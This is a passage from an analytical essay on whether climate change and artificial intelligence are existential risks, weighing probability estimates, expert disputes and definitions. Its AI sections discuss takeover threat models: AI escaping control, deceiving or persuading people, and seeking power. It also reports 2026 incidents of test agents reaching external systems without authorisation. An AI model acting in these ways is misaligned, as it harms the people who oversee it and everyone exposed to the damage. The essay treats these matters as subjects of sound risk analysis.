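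4. To decide what to give up now for a little more consumption later, we multiply the worth of an extra unit in each possible future by the probability of that future, and add up the results.

The table does this with made-up probabilities for a thin tail and a fat one.

| Consumption left | Worth of an extra unit | Chance (thin tail) | Worth × chance | Chance (fat tail) | Worth × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
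| 10% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 800 | 12.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 2,700 | 370 |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 1 in 10³² | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 6,400 | 15,625 |

With the thin tail, the total stays barely above 1 however many rows we add, but with the fat tail it grows without limit, because each row adds more than the one before. The expected loss of well-being is unbounded for the same reason. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything they have to make those terrible futures slightly less poor.

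Weitzman didn't take it literally. He set a minimum level of consumption and showed that the answer depends heavily on that minimum. In the table, the fat-tailed total is 13.5 if the minimum is 1% of normal consumption and about 16,000 if it is 0.01%. Nobody could live on either amount, so choosing the minimum is a judgement about how bad it would be for everyone to die.

Other economists objected to this part of the argument. William Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions, one of which is that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people get poorer. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if there is a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Another problem is that the theorem could apply to any hazard whose scale we have to estimate from limited data, and we can't spend almost everything on each of them.

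Another objection is that the worst warming would arrive slowly. Gerard Roe and Yoram Bauman showed that if climate sensitivity is very high, the oceans delay most of the extra warming for centuries or longer, which would give people time to notice and respond, although they couldn't quickly undo the damage. Very high sensitivity also looks less likely now. From the studies available in 2009, Weitzman put the chance of a sensitivity above 7°C at 5%, whereas the IPCC now gives about the same chance to values above 5°C.

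The theorem is a good reason not to base climate policy only on the most likely outcome. But it can't show whether warming could end humanity, because its second step assumes that extreme heat would leave people with almost nothing.

### Whether researchers neglect the worst cases

Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000, the same as his estimate for nuclear war. He thinks heat alone is very unlikely to make the whole planet uninhabitable, but that scientists know too little about extreme warming to rule out an existential catastrophe. In a long 2022 review, John Halstead built several models of the risk that climate change directly causes human extinction, and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. He argued that even after very severe warming, large areas would stay cool enough for people to live in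 and farm.

These estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 1 in 10,000 per century, but Halstead's covers only extinction that climate change causes directly.

Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers haven't studied the extremes enough for anyone to be reassured. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate, of which only 9% discussed extreme health effects or wider breakdowns such as famine and conflict in any detail. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports has dealt with catastrophic climate change. They suggest that scientists focus on milder warming because the Paris Agreement set targets of 1.5 and 2°C, complicated disasters are harder to model, and scientists don't want to look alarmist.

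Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for concern:

- Climate change contributed to the collapse of some past societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- Many smaller stresses, such as crop failures and financial losses, could combine until whole systems fail at once.
- It could leave humanity unable to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war.

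These are reasons to investigate the risk of extinction, but Kemp and colleagues don't estimate its probability. They avoid the standard definition of existential risk because they find it too ambiguous for scientific work. Instead, they call a hazard an "extinction threat" if it is a "plausible and significant contributor" to the total risk of extinction. This definition is hardly more precise, as they partly admit when they say that terms such as "plausible" are necessarily ambiguous.

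Burgess and colleagues agree that researchers should study catastrophes, but deny that the field has neglected them. They found that about half of the mentions of emissions scenarios in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts were of the two most extreme, which many experts now consider implausible. They also object to the scenario behind Kemp and colleagues' estimate that around 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070. That scenario assumes heavy reliance on coal and no climate policy in 2100.

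Burgess and colleagues cite projected damage of about 2% to 15% of the world economy in 2100 under the more moderate scenario. Even on pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person would more than double in most countries. They also worry about what people do when they expect the worst. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, for instance, helped lead several countries to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion.

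*Reply to Burgess et al*, by Kemp, Xu and colleagues, answers that counting mentions of hot scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophes. This seems right, because a researcher can use the hottest scenario to estimate wheat yields without asking what would happen if several countries banned food exports at once. Burgess and colleagues are also right that the figure of 2 billion people isn't a forecast for the path the world is on. So researchers may have paid too much attention to implausible emissions and too little to what would happen if societies started to break down. The forecast of growing wealth is reassuring about ordinary damage, but much less so about breakdown, which the economic models mostly leave out.

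### Why some researchers reject the question

In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) say researchers shouldn't ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk. They argue that the risk is a matter of degree, that climate change does harm in many ways at once and alongside other dangers, and that the usual definition is too vague to settle the question. They also accuse some researchers, including Ord, of answering an easier question instead, such as whether warming would make the Earth uninhabitable.

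They describe two worlds that both warm by 3°C to show that temperature alone is not enough to judge the risk. The warming may be entirely manageable in a world where countries cooperate, trust their institutions and have the technology to adapt, but it could be catastrophic in one where countries are in conflict and mass-producing autonomous weapons.

When causes interact like this, we can't divide the blame neatly. Suppose a nuclear war breaks out only if a drought coincides with a border dispute. Preventing either would prevent the war, so we could blame the whole war on each, and the shares would add up to 200%. We therefore can't rank hazards by adding up the harm each contributes to. We can still ask how much lower the total risk would be with less warming, which is close to the question Beard and Kemp recommend.

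Their objection about degree is weaker, because a minimum probability turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no answer, just as a cutoff does when doctors diagnose high blood pressure. Beard and Kemp suggest reducing the vagueness by saying exactly what is at risk, such as humanity or global industrial society. That is good advice, and following it requires separating three claims that the phrase "climate change is existential" combines.

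### Three different claims

The table applies the five questions from the previous section to each claim.

| Question | It threatens low-lying states | It makes other catastrophes more likely | It may itself end humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose existence? | That of states such as Tuvalu | Humanity's, indirectly | Humanity's |
| What is the worst outcome? | People can no longer live on the islands | War, disease or a failed recovery ends humanity or ruins its future | Extinction or permanent collapse |
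| Over what period? | Decades to a few centuries | Mostly this century | The next century (Ord) or all time (Halstead) |
| How likely? | A serious possibility, with no agreed figure | Some increase is plausible, but nobody knows how much | About 1 in 1,000 (Ord); hard to get above 1 in 100,000 for direct extinction (Halstead) |
| What response? | Emissions stay high and adaptation falls short | Politics and emissions continue roughly as now | Ord counts the responses he expects |

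The claim about low-lying states is the best supported. Tuvalu stands barely two metres above the sea. The sea around Solomon Islands is rising 7 to 10 mm a year, and the country's prime minister told COP31 that several inhabited islands had already disappeared. At 10 mm a year, the sea would take two centuries to rise two metres, but storm waves and salt in the drinking water could drive people out much sooner.

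Paul Kench and colleagues found in 2018 that Tuvalu's total land area had grown by 2.9% over about four decades, because waves pile up sand and coral rubble on some islands while eroding others. Rising seas therefore may not simply submerge the islands. But a slightly larger island isn't necessarily habitable if it floods more often, and the sea is likely to rise faster than it did during those four decades.

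Tuvalu also shows why a preventable hazard can still threaten someone's existence. Humanity as a whole could prevent most of the danger, which Tuvalu can't do alone. Teo said his country was building higher ground and stronger coastal defences, but that these wouldn't be enough unless the rest of the world cut its emissions.

In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that a state doesn't necessarily lose its statehood when it loses one of its defining elements, such as territory. Tuvalu could therefore remain a state after all its people had left. That might protect its fishing rights and its vote at the UN, but most people would say something had stopped existing.

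Christian Huggel and colleagues proposed a definition in 2022 that covers such cases. They count a risk as existential if it threatens the existence of a person, a community, a state or humanity as a whole, by endangering either survival or basic human needs. Applying the word to people, communities and states as well as humanity is close to everyday English. Including basic needs is more doubtful, because people can go without adequate food or shelter for years and survive. It would make much ordinary poverty existential, which is the kind of broadening that critics of the word complain about.

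The second claim is that climate change is an existential risk factor, meaning that it makes other catastrophes more likely. The first steps in this argument are well supported. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four largest maize-producing regions, which found that the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production would rise from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. That would make food more expensive and could cause hunger in poor countries. The evidence that such shocks lead to war is much weaker. Kemp and colleagues say only that climate change is "possibly" a risk factor for conflict, especially where ethnic conflict already exists. They also mapped fragile states, extreme heat and the capitals of nuclear powers, but a map can't show that heat would lead any government to use nuclear weapons.

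Even a small effect could matter, however. If warming made nuclear war a tenth more likely, Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would rise by 1 in 10,000, which alone would reach the illustrative threshold. Nobody has good evidence that the right figure is a tenth rather than a hundredth, so this possibility is a reason to do more research but not to state a probability yet.

Some responses to climate change could also add to the risk. Aircraft could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, but if a war or another disaster stopped the flights for long enough, the temperature would rise abruptly. Beard and Kemp think that such a scheme would probably improve the average outcome but make the worst outcomes worse. It could therefore appear to work for decades while increasing existential risk.

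The third claim, that climate change may itself end humanity, has the least support. Nobody has described in detail how warming within the IPCC's likely range would kill everyone. The more extreme mechanisms are speculative. In one simulation that Kemp and colleagues cite, low clouds over the oceans break up when carbon dioxide reaches a very high level, adding about 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues say carbon dioxide could approach that level by the end of this century, but this would probably take far higher emissions than current policies imply.

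Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is above the illustrative threshold, so someone who accepts it can still call climate change an existential risk in the technical sense. But most people would take "an existential threat to humanity" to mean a much higher chance, so the number should come with the label. Someone who accepts Halstead's estimate would have to rely on the indirect routes to justify the label.

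Foresight alone doesn't justify leaving climate change off the list. It has helped, since governments and companies acted on the warnings and projected emissions fell. But Business Standard also reports that, according to the research group Climate Action Tracker, overall climate action has stalled for five years in a row. If governments abandoned their policies, or scientists found stronger evidence for something like the cloud mechanism, the probability would rise again, even though people had seen the danger coming.

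## Artificial intelligence: an uncertain hazard that some call an engineering problem

Scientists know how carbon dioxide warms the planet, and they argue mainly about how bad the worst case could be. With artificial intelligence (AI), they also disagree about how the worst case would happen and whether ordinary engineering can prevent it.

### From the 2023 statement to the quarrel of 2026

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Gulf News, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the leading American laboratories. The statement used "extinction" rather than "existential", so readers could tell what it meant. But it gave no probability, period or mechanism,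 so someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 could sign it alongside someone who thought it was 1 in 3.

The disagreement returned to the news on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He accused it and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself. His post had about 90 million views within a day, according to Huxiu's Chinese account, *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

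Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such fears "complete nonsense" (Bolt, 2026, *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'*). He also dismissed the predictions as irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*) and as a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, described earlier, give little support to the claim that the predictions are a distraction, at least for individual readers.

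Huang also said there was "zero chance AI will end the world by 2030", according to Financial Express. This doesn't strictly contradict Hubinger, whose decade runs to 2036, because someone could believe the risk is zero until 2030 and 10% over the following six years. The two men do disagree, since Huang thinks people make up figures like 10%, but a headline that contrasts "zero" with "10%" compares different periods.

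Other replies were milder. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the situation was "still controllable, and it can be managed", Gulf News reported, but he also wanted governments to regulate AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about extinction, said his fears weren't about current systems and that human misuse was the greater risk for the next year or two. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued in August that the bigger danger was a single company or government controlling AI. If that control became worldwide and permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe on the broad definition, so his view may be closer than it seems to that of the people he was criticising.

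Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia supplies much of the hardware that AI runs on, while some sceptics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from warnings that make their products sound powerful. The newsletter Big Technology considers this an implausible marketing plan, because the warnings could lead to pauses that would hurt both companies' plans to go public. Coxon left two months before he was due to receive more of his shares. These motives are a reason to check people's arguments carefully, but we can't judge from them how dangerous AI is.

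In November, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI could go rogue and try to take over the world, according to Head Topics' *Experts Warn AI Apocalypse Risk Is Exceptionally High Within Three Years*. Such an attempt could fail, so its probability differs from that of a catastrophe. In early December, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, called for a moratorium on training the most advanced models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, described a "suicidal, crazy race" and thought there might be only about six months left to restrain it. Fakti's *AI Could Destroy Humanity* contrasts these warnings with the view of Sir John Lazar, the president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, who denied that AI will inevitably determine its own future and said that people could keep control with the right rules. His denial of inevitability is still compatible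 with a 10% or even a 50% risk.

### What "an engineering problem" leaves open

Huang separates AI incidents that engineers can observe, reproduce and fix from hypotheses about the end of civilisation, according to Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*. He would handle the incidents with testing and monitoring, and he wants several independent bodies to inspect AI companies much as auditors inspect accounts. Russell, who fears extinction, wants a similar but stricter approach, with licensing like that for aviation and medicine.

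Calling AI an engineering problem mostly identifies who should work on it. It doesn't show that AI can't be an existential risk, as some people conclude. That conclusion also requires that a solution exists, that people will find it in time, and that everyone who matters will use it. Deflecting an asteroid is an engineering problem too, and people once thought the same of building a perpetual-motion machine, which is impossible.

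In one sense, a solution certainly exists. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). But people who want the benefits of very advanced AI need a way to build it and still control it, and Bengio says companies have no reliable way to do this yet. Swoboda and colleagues describe two reasons why it may be hard. First, we are bad at specifying exactly what we want, like King Midas, whose wish turned his food to gold. Second, staying switched on and acquiring resources will usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. These arguments are not proofs, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene.

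Even if there is a solution, it might come too late. If a reliable method of control and a dangerously capable system are each equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 15 years from now, there is a 50% chance that the dangerous system comes first. If developers delay that system by five years while safety research continues at the same pace, the chance falls to 12.5%. This is the basic case for slowing down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do in September 2026. The benefit will be smaller if safety researchers need the newest systems to make progress, because the delay then slows them too.

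The third claim may be the hardest to establish. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote in November that a good outcome was possible, but that it would probably require the whole industry to leave the "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each had a 95% chance of using the safe method, the chance that all ten used it would be

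0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

assuming they decided independently. At 99% each, it would be about 90%. One careless developer might not be enough to cause a catastrophe, since the others could use their safer systems to contain the damage, but nobody knows whether that would work.

Huang thinks only laboratories with enormous computing power can create serious risks, which would make inspection manageable. But he also observes that people anywhere can download and modify an openly published model, which makes it harder to keep the number of developers small. Competition adds to the difficulty. In 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing models whose risks it couldn't control, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate the industry. Laws such as California's SB 53 cover only some developers.

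Someone could be fairly optimistic about all three claims and still estimate a large risk. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold is about 73%. That leaves a 27% chance that somebody builds dangerous AI without an adequate safeguard. If that had a 5% chance of ending humanity, the total risk would be about 1.4%. To get the total below 1 in 10,000, we would have to be 99.8% sure that all three claims were true. Anyone with good grounds for that much confidence can stop calling AI an existential risk, but an engineer's ordinary confidence that most problems have solutions falls well short of it.

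### Chances to intervene

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more detailed case for optimism in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to the 2023 statement. They accept that AI could conceivably cause extinction, but think people would have several "checkpoints" at which to stop it. AI depends on us for electricity, chips and repairs, and would continue to until somebody had automated everything from mining to manufacturing. To kill people directly, it would need control of weapons, which governments could refuse to give it.

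Richards and colleagues also deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone explains extinction, but it isn't very reassuring, because it suggests that a species can help cause a mass extinction without being intelligent or hostile.

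Swoboda and colleagues see value in the checkpoints that come before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. They doubt the later ones, because such a system could probably trick or persuade people into giving it what it needed. Their reply depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. If the definition includes being better than us at planning and persuasion, we would expect it to outwit us. But the definition doesn't settle whether anybody can build such a system or how much persuasion can achieve.

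The checkpoints argument also has a simpler gap. Its conclusion, that people will be able to prevent a catastrophe, supports a low best-action risk but not a low expected-response risk. Richards and colleagues partly filled this gap by suggesting that AI researchers must consider extinction a remote possibility, since most wouldn't want to halt their research or have governments control it as tightly as nuclear weapons. That evidence looks weaker now that Bengio wants companies to stop training their most advanced models.

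In 2026, test agents from more than one leading AI company reached external computer systems without authorisation, as Veiga (2026) describes in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. People had foreseen failures of this kind, and isolating a system during a test is an ordinary precaution, so the incidents are good evidence that developers don't always apply the solutions they already have. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the others.

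For example, take a path with four steps: an agent escapes control, it does enormous damage, people fail to stop it, and nobody survives. If we give the first step a 50% chance and the other three 10% each, the total risk is 0.05%. Seeing an agent escape makes the first step certain but only doubles the total, to 0.1%. The incidents would matter more if they also raised our estimates for the later steps. If they convinced us that people respond badly to such emergencies, and we raised each of those steps to 20%, the total would be 0.8%.

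Engineers can also learn from small failures, which is how flying became so safe. This supports Huang's approach. But engineers need to be able to study what went wrong and try again, and nobody knows how much they can learn about far more capable systems from the failures of today's.

### Whether anyone can put a number on it

Some critics object to giving any probability. Abbass called such percentages "absolutely unscientific", and Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". Huang cited Hinton's failed 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Ten years later, there were more jobs for radiologists than ever.

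The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as an insurer does with accident records, on a theory, as an astronomer does with the laws of motion, or on personal judgement. Nobody has comparable records or theory for human extinction by AI, so the estimates are personal judgements that look more rigorous than they are. We also can't check how good the forecasters are at this kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard. They prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is large or negligible.

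Ball also thinks the industry has persuaded journalists that the people who build AI must know best what it will do to us. This is a fair criticism, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone good at predicting how governments will behave. It applies equally to Huang's "zero" and Hubinger's 10%.

The main reply is that a decision needs at least a rough estimate. A government that does nothing because the numbers are unreliable is acting as though the risk were low. By Price's low-bar argument, this assumption needs evidence more than any other when everyone's life is at stake.

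We can sometimes avoid choosing a number by asking how high the risk would have to be to justify a policy. Say that a pause in training would cost the equivalent of 10 million lives, because medical advances would arrive later, and would remove a tenth of whatever extinction risk there is. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the pause breaks even when

0.1 × p × 8 billion = 10 million,

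which gives p = 1.25%. At Hubinger's 10%, the pause is clearly worthwhile. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, so the experts' figure would support the pause and the superforecasters' would not.

If independent inspections also removed a tenth of the risk but did only as much harm as 100,000 deaths, they would break even at a risk of 1 in 8,000, far below either median. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the estimates are too unreliable to settle whether to pause, but we don't need a precise estimate to justify inspections. Even Huang, who thinks the chance is zero by 2030, supports inspections.

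### How AI could kill everyone

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs its own explanation, separate from any argument that AI could do terrible harm. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and some might adapt to almost any disaster. Russell suggests that an out-of-control AI could cause extinction by using robots to make and spread new pathogens, or by hacking into early-warning systems and convincing people to start a nuclear war. He adds that a more capable system might find methods we can't anticipate, just as chimpanzees couldn't list all the ways humans could wipe them out. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

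In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat by looking for one. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to do harm). For each, they asked what it would take to kill every human and what an AI would have to contribute.

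Nuclear war seemed the least likely to cause extinction, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered for existing arsenals to kill them all. A pathogen could come closer, but even one that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, and something would then have to find and kill them. In the geoengineering scenario, an AI would arrange for huge quantities of gases to be made that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for a very long time. In principle, this could make the planet uninhabitable.

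Vermeer and colleagues couldn't show that AI could definitely cause extinction in any of the three scenarios, but they couldn't rule it out either. They concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintenance, and the ability to deceive or persuade people so that they helped it or failed to notice. Extinction would probably take a long time, which would give people a chance to respond.

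This supports some of what Richards and colleagues say about checkpoints. But the study covers only extinction, and it assesses what is possible rather than how likely it is. An AI that took permanent control but left most people alive would face far fewer obstacles.

### Slower routes

So far, the argument has mostly been about what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls "decisive" risk, in which a sudden, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ord likewise describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller, familiar disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Hinton has described his fears as different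 from worries about AI ethics, but on Kasirzadeh's account the harms that concern ethicists could eventually lead to the outcome that concerns Hinton.

The accumulative argument depends on how quickly society repairs the damage. Suppose a society starts with a resilience of 100 and collapses if a shock exceeds the resilience it has left. Each year, AI removes 5 points and people restore 3. After 31 years, resilience is down to 38, and a shock of 40, which the society would once have survived, makes it collapse. If people restore 5 points a year instead, the damage doesn't accumulate. We would therefore need evidence that AI does harm faster than people repair it and that the collapse would be permanent, not just that AI does many kinds of harm.

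*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could slowly lose power to AI without any collapse. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so people who are treated badly can strike, leave or refuse to fight. If AI did most of the work, states and companies would have less reason to serve people's interests. Each step, such as replacing an adviser with a cheaper and better system, might look sensible, and anyone who refused would lose ground to rivals. Voters could object, but whoever controlled the new wealth could use it to influence politics and culture.

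Sienicki and Sienicki would call the result an existential catastrophe only if humanity permanently lost both its influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions isn't enough, because people may still be able to take them back. Even permanent disempowerment might not meet the standard definitions if everyone lived comfortably. Someone who values comfort above all might value that future at 70 and a free one at 100. That 30% loss is too small to count as existential if the threshold is 50%. Someone who puts self-government first might value the same future at 5, a 95% loss that would pass the threshold.

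*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that existing or near-term AI could make other catastrophes more likely, even without superintelligence. For example, rivalry over AI could discourage countries from cooperating and encourage them to build autonomous weapons, which might make war more likely. Surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens, and disinformation makes it harder to respond to emergencies. But the paper leaves aside most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, such as by helping people detect a pandemic early, so its examples show how AI could add to the danger but not whether it does so on balance.

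### Whether the slower routes blur the word

Swoboda and colleagues would limit "existential risk" mainly to extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate are discussing. This would make many arguments clearer but, like any extinction-only definition, would exclude a permanent loss of human control.

"Existential risk" can include slow catastrophes without becoming vague, because it makes little difference to the size of the loss whether it takes an afternoon or a century. The term becomes vague when people apply it to the early steps of a process instead of the catastrophe at the end. A biased hiring program might add slightly to distrust, which might weaken a government, which might then handle a crisis badly. If that made the program an existential risk, almost every social problem would be one. "Existential risk factor" is a better term for these early steps, but even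 that requires some evidence that they make a catastrophe more likely.

The table answers the five questions for a claim about takeover and a claim about accumulation.

| Question | AI escapes control and takes over | AI gradually weakens society or human control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose existence? | Humanity's, or that of a future worth having | Humanity's, or that of a future people can still shape |
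| What is the worst outcome, and is it direct? | Extinction or permanent loss of control, caused directly by AI | Permanent collapse after some further shock, or permanent disempowerment |
| Over what period? | The next decade (Hubinger), by 2100 (tournament) or the next century (Ord) | Probably decades, with no clear point of no return |
| How likely, and who says so? | Over 10% (Hubinger); about 10% (Ord); medians of 3% (experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) for extinction caused by AI | No agreed figure |
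| What response? | Ord and the forecasters allow for the efforts they expect | People repair the damage more slowly than AI causes it |

The estimates in the takeover column measure slightly different things, since Ord includes outcomes other than extinction and the forecasters include extinction through misuse. Even the lowest estimate is 38 times the illustrative threshold of 1 in 10,000. People who accept any of them can call AI an existential risk, provided they give the number and its source. Critics can reasonably answer that all these numbers are guesses, but to reject the label they need a reason to think the true figure is dozens of times lower than the superforecasters' guess.

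Nobody can yet make an equally definite claim about accumulation. Current AI may be an existential risk factor, and researchers could test parts of that claim by measuring whether the institutions it damages are recovering.
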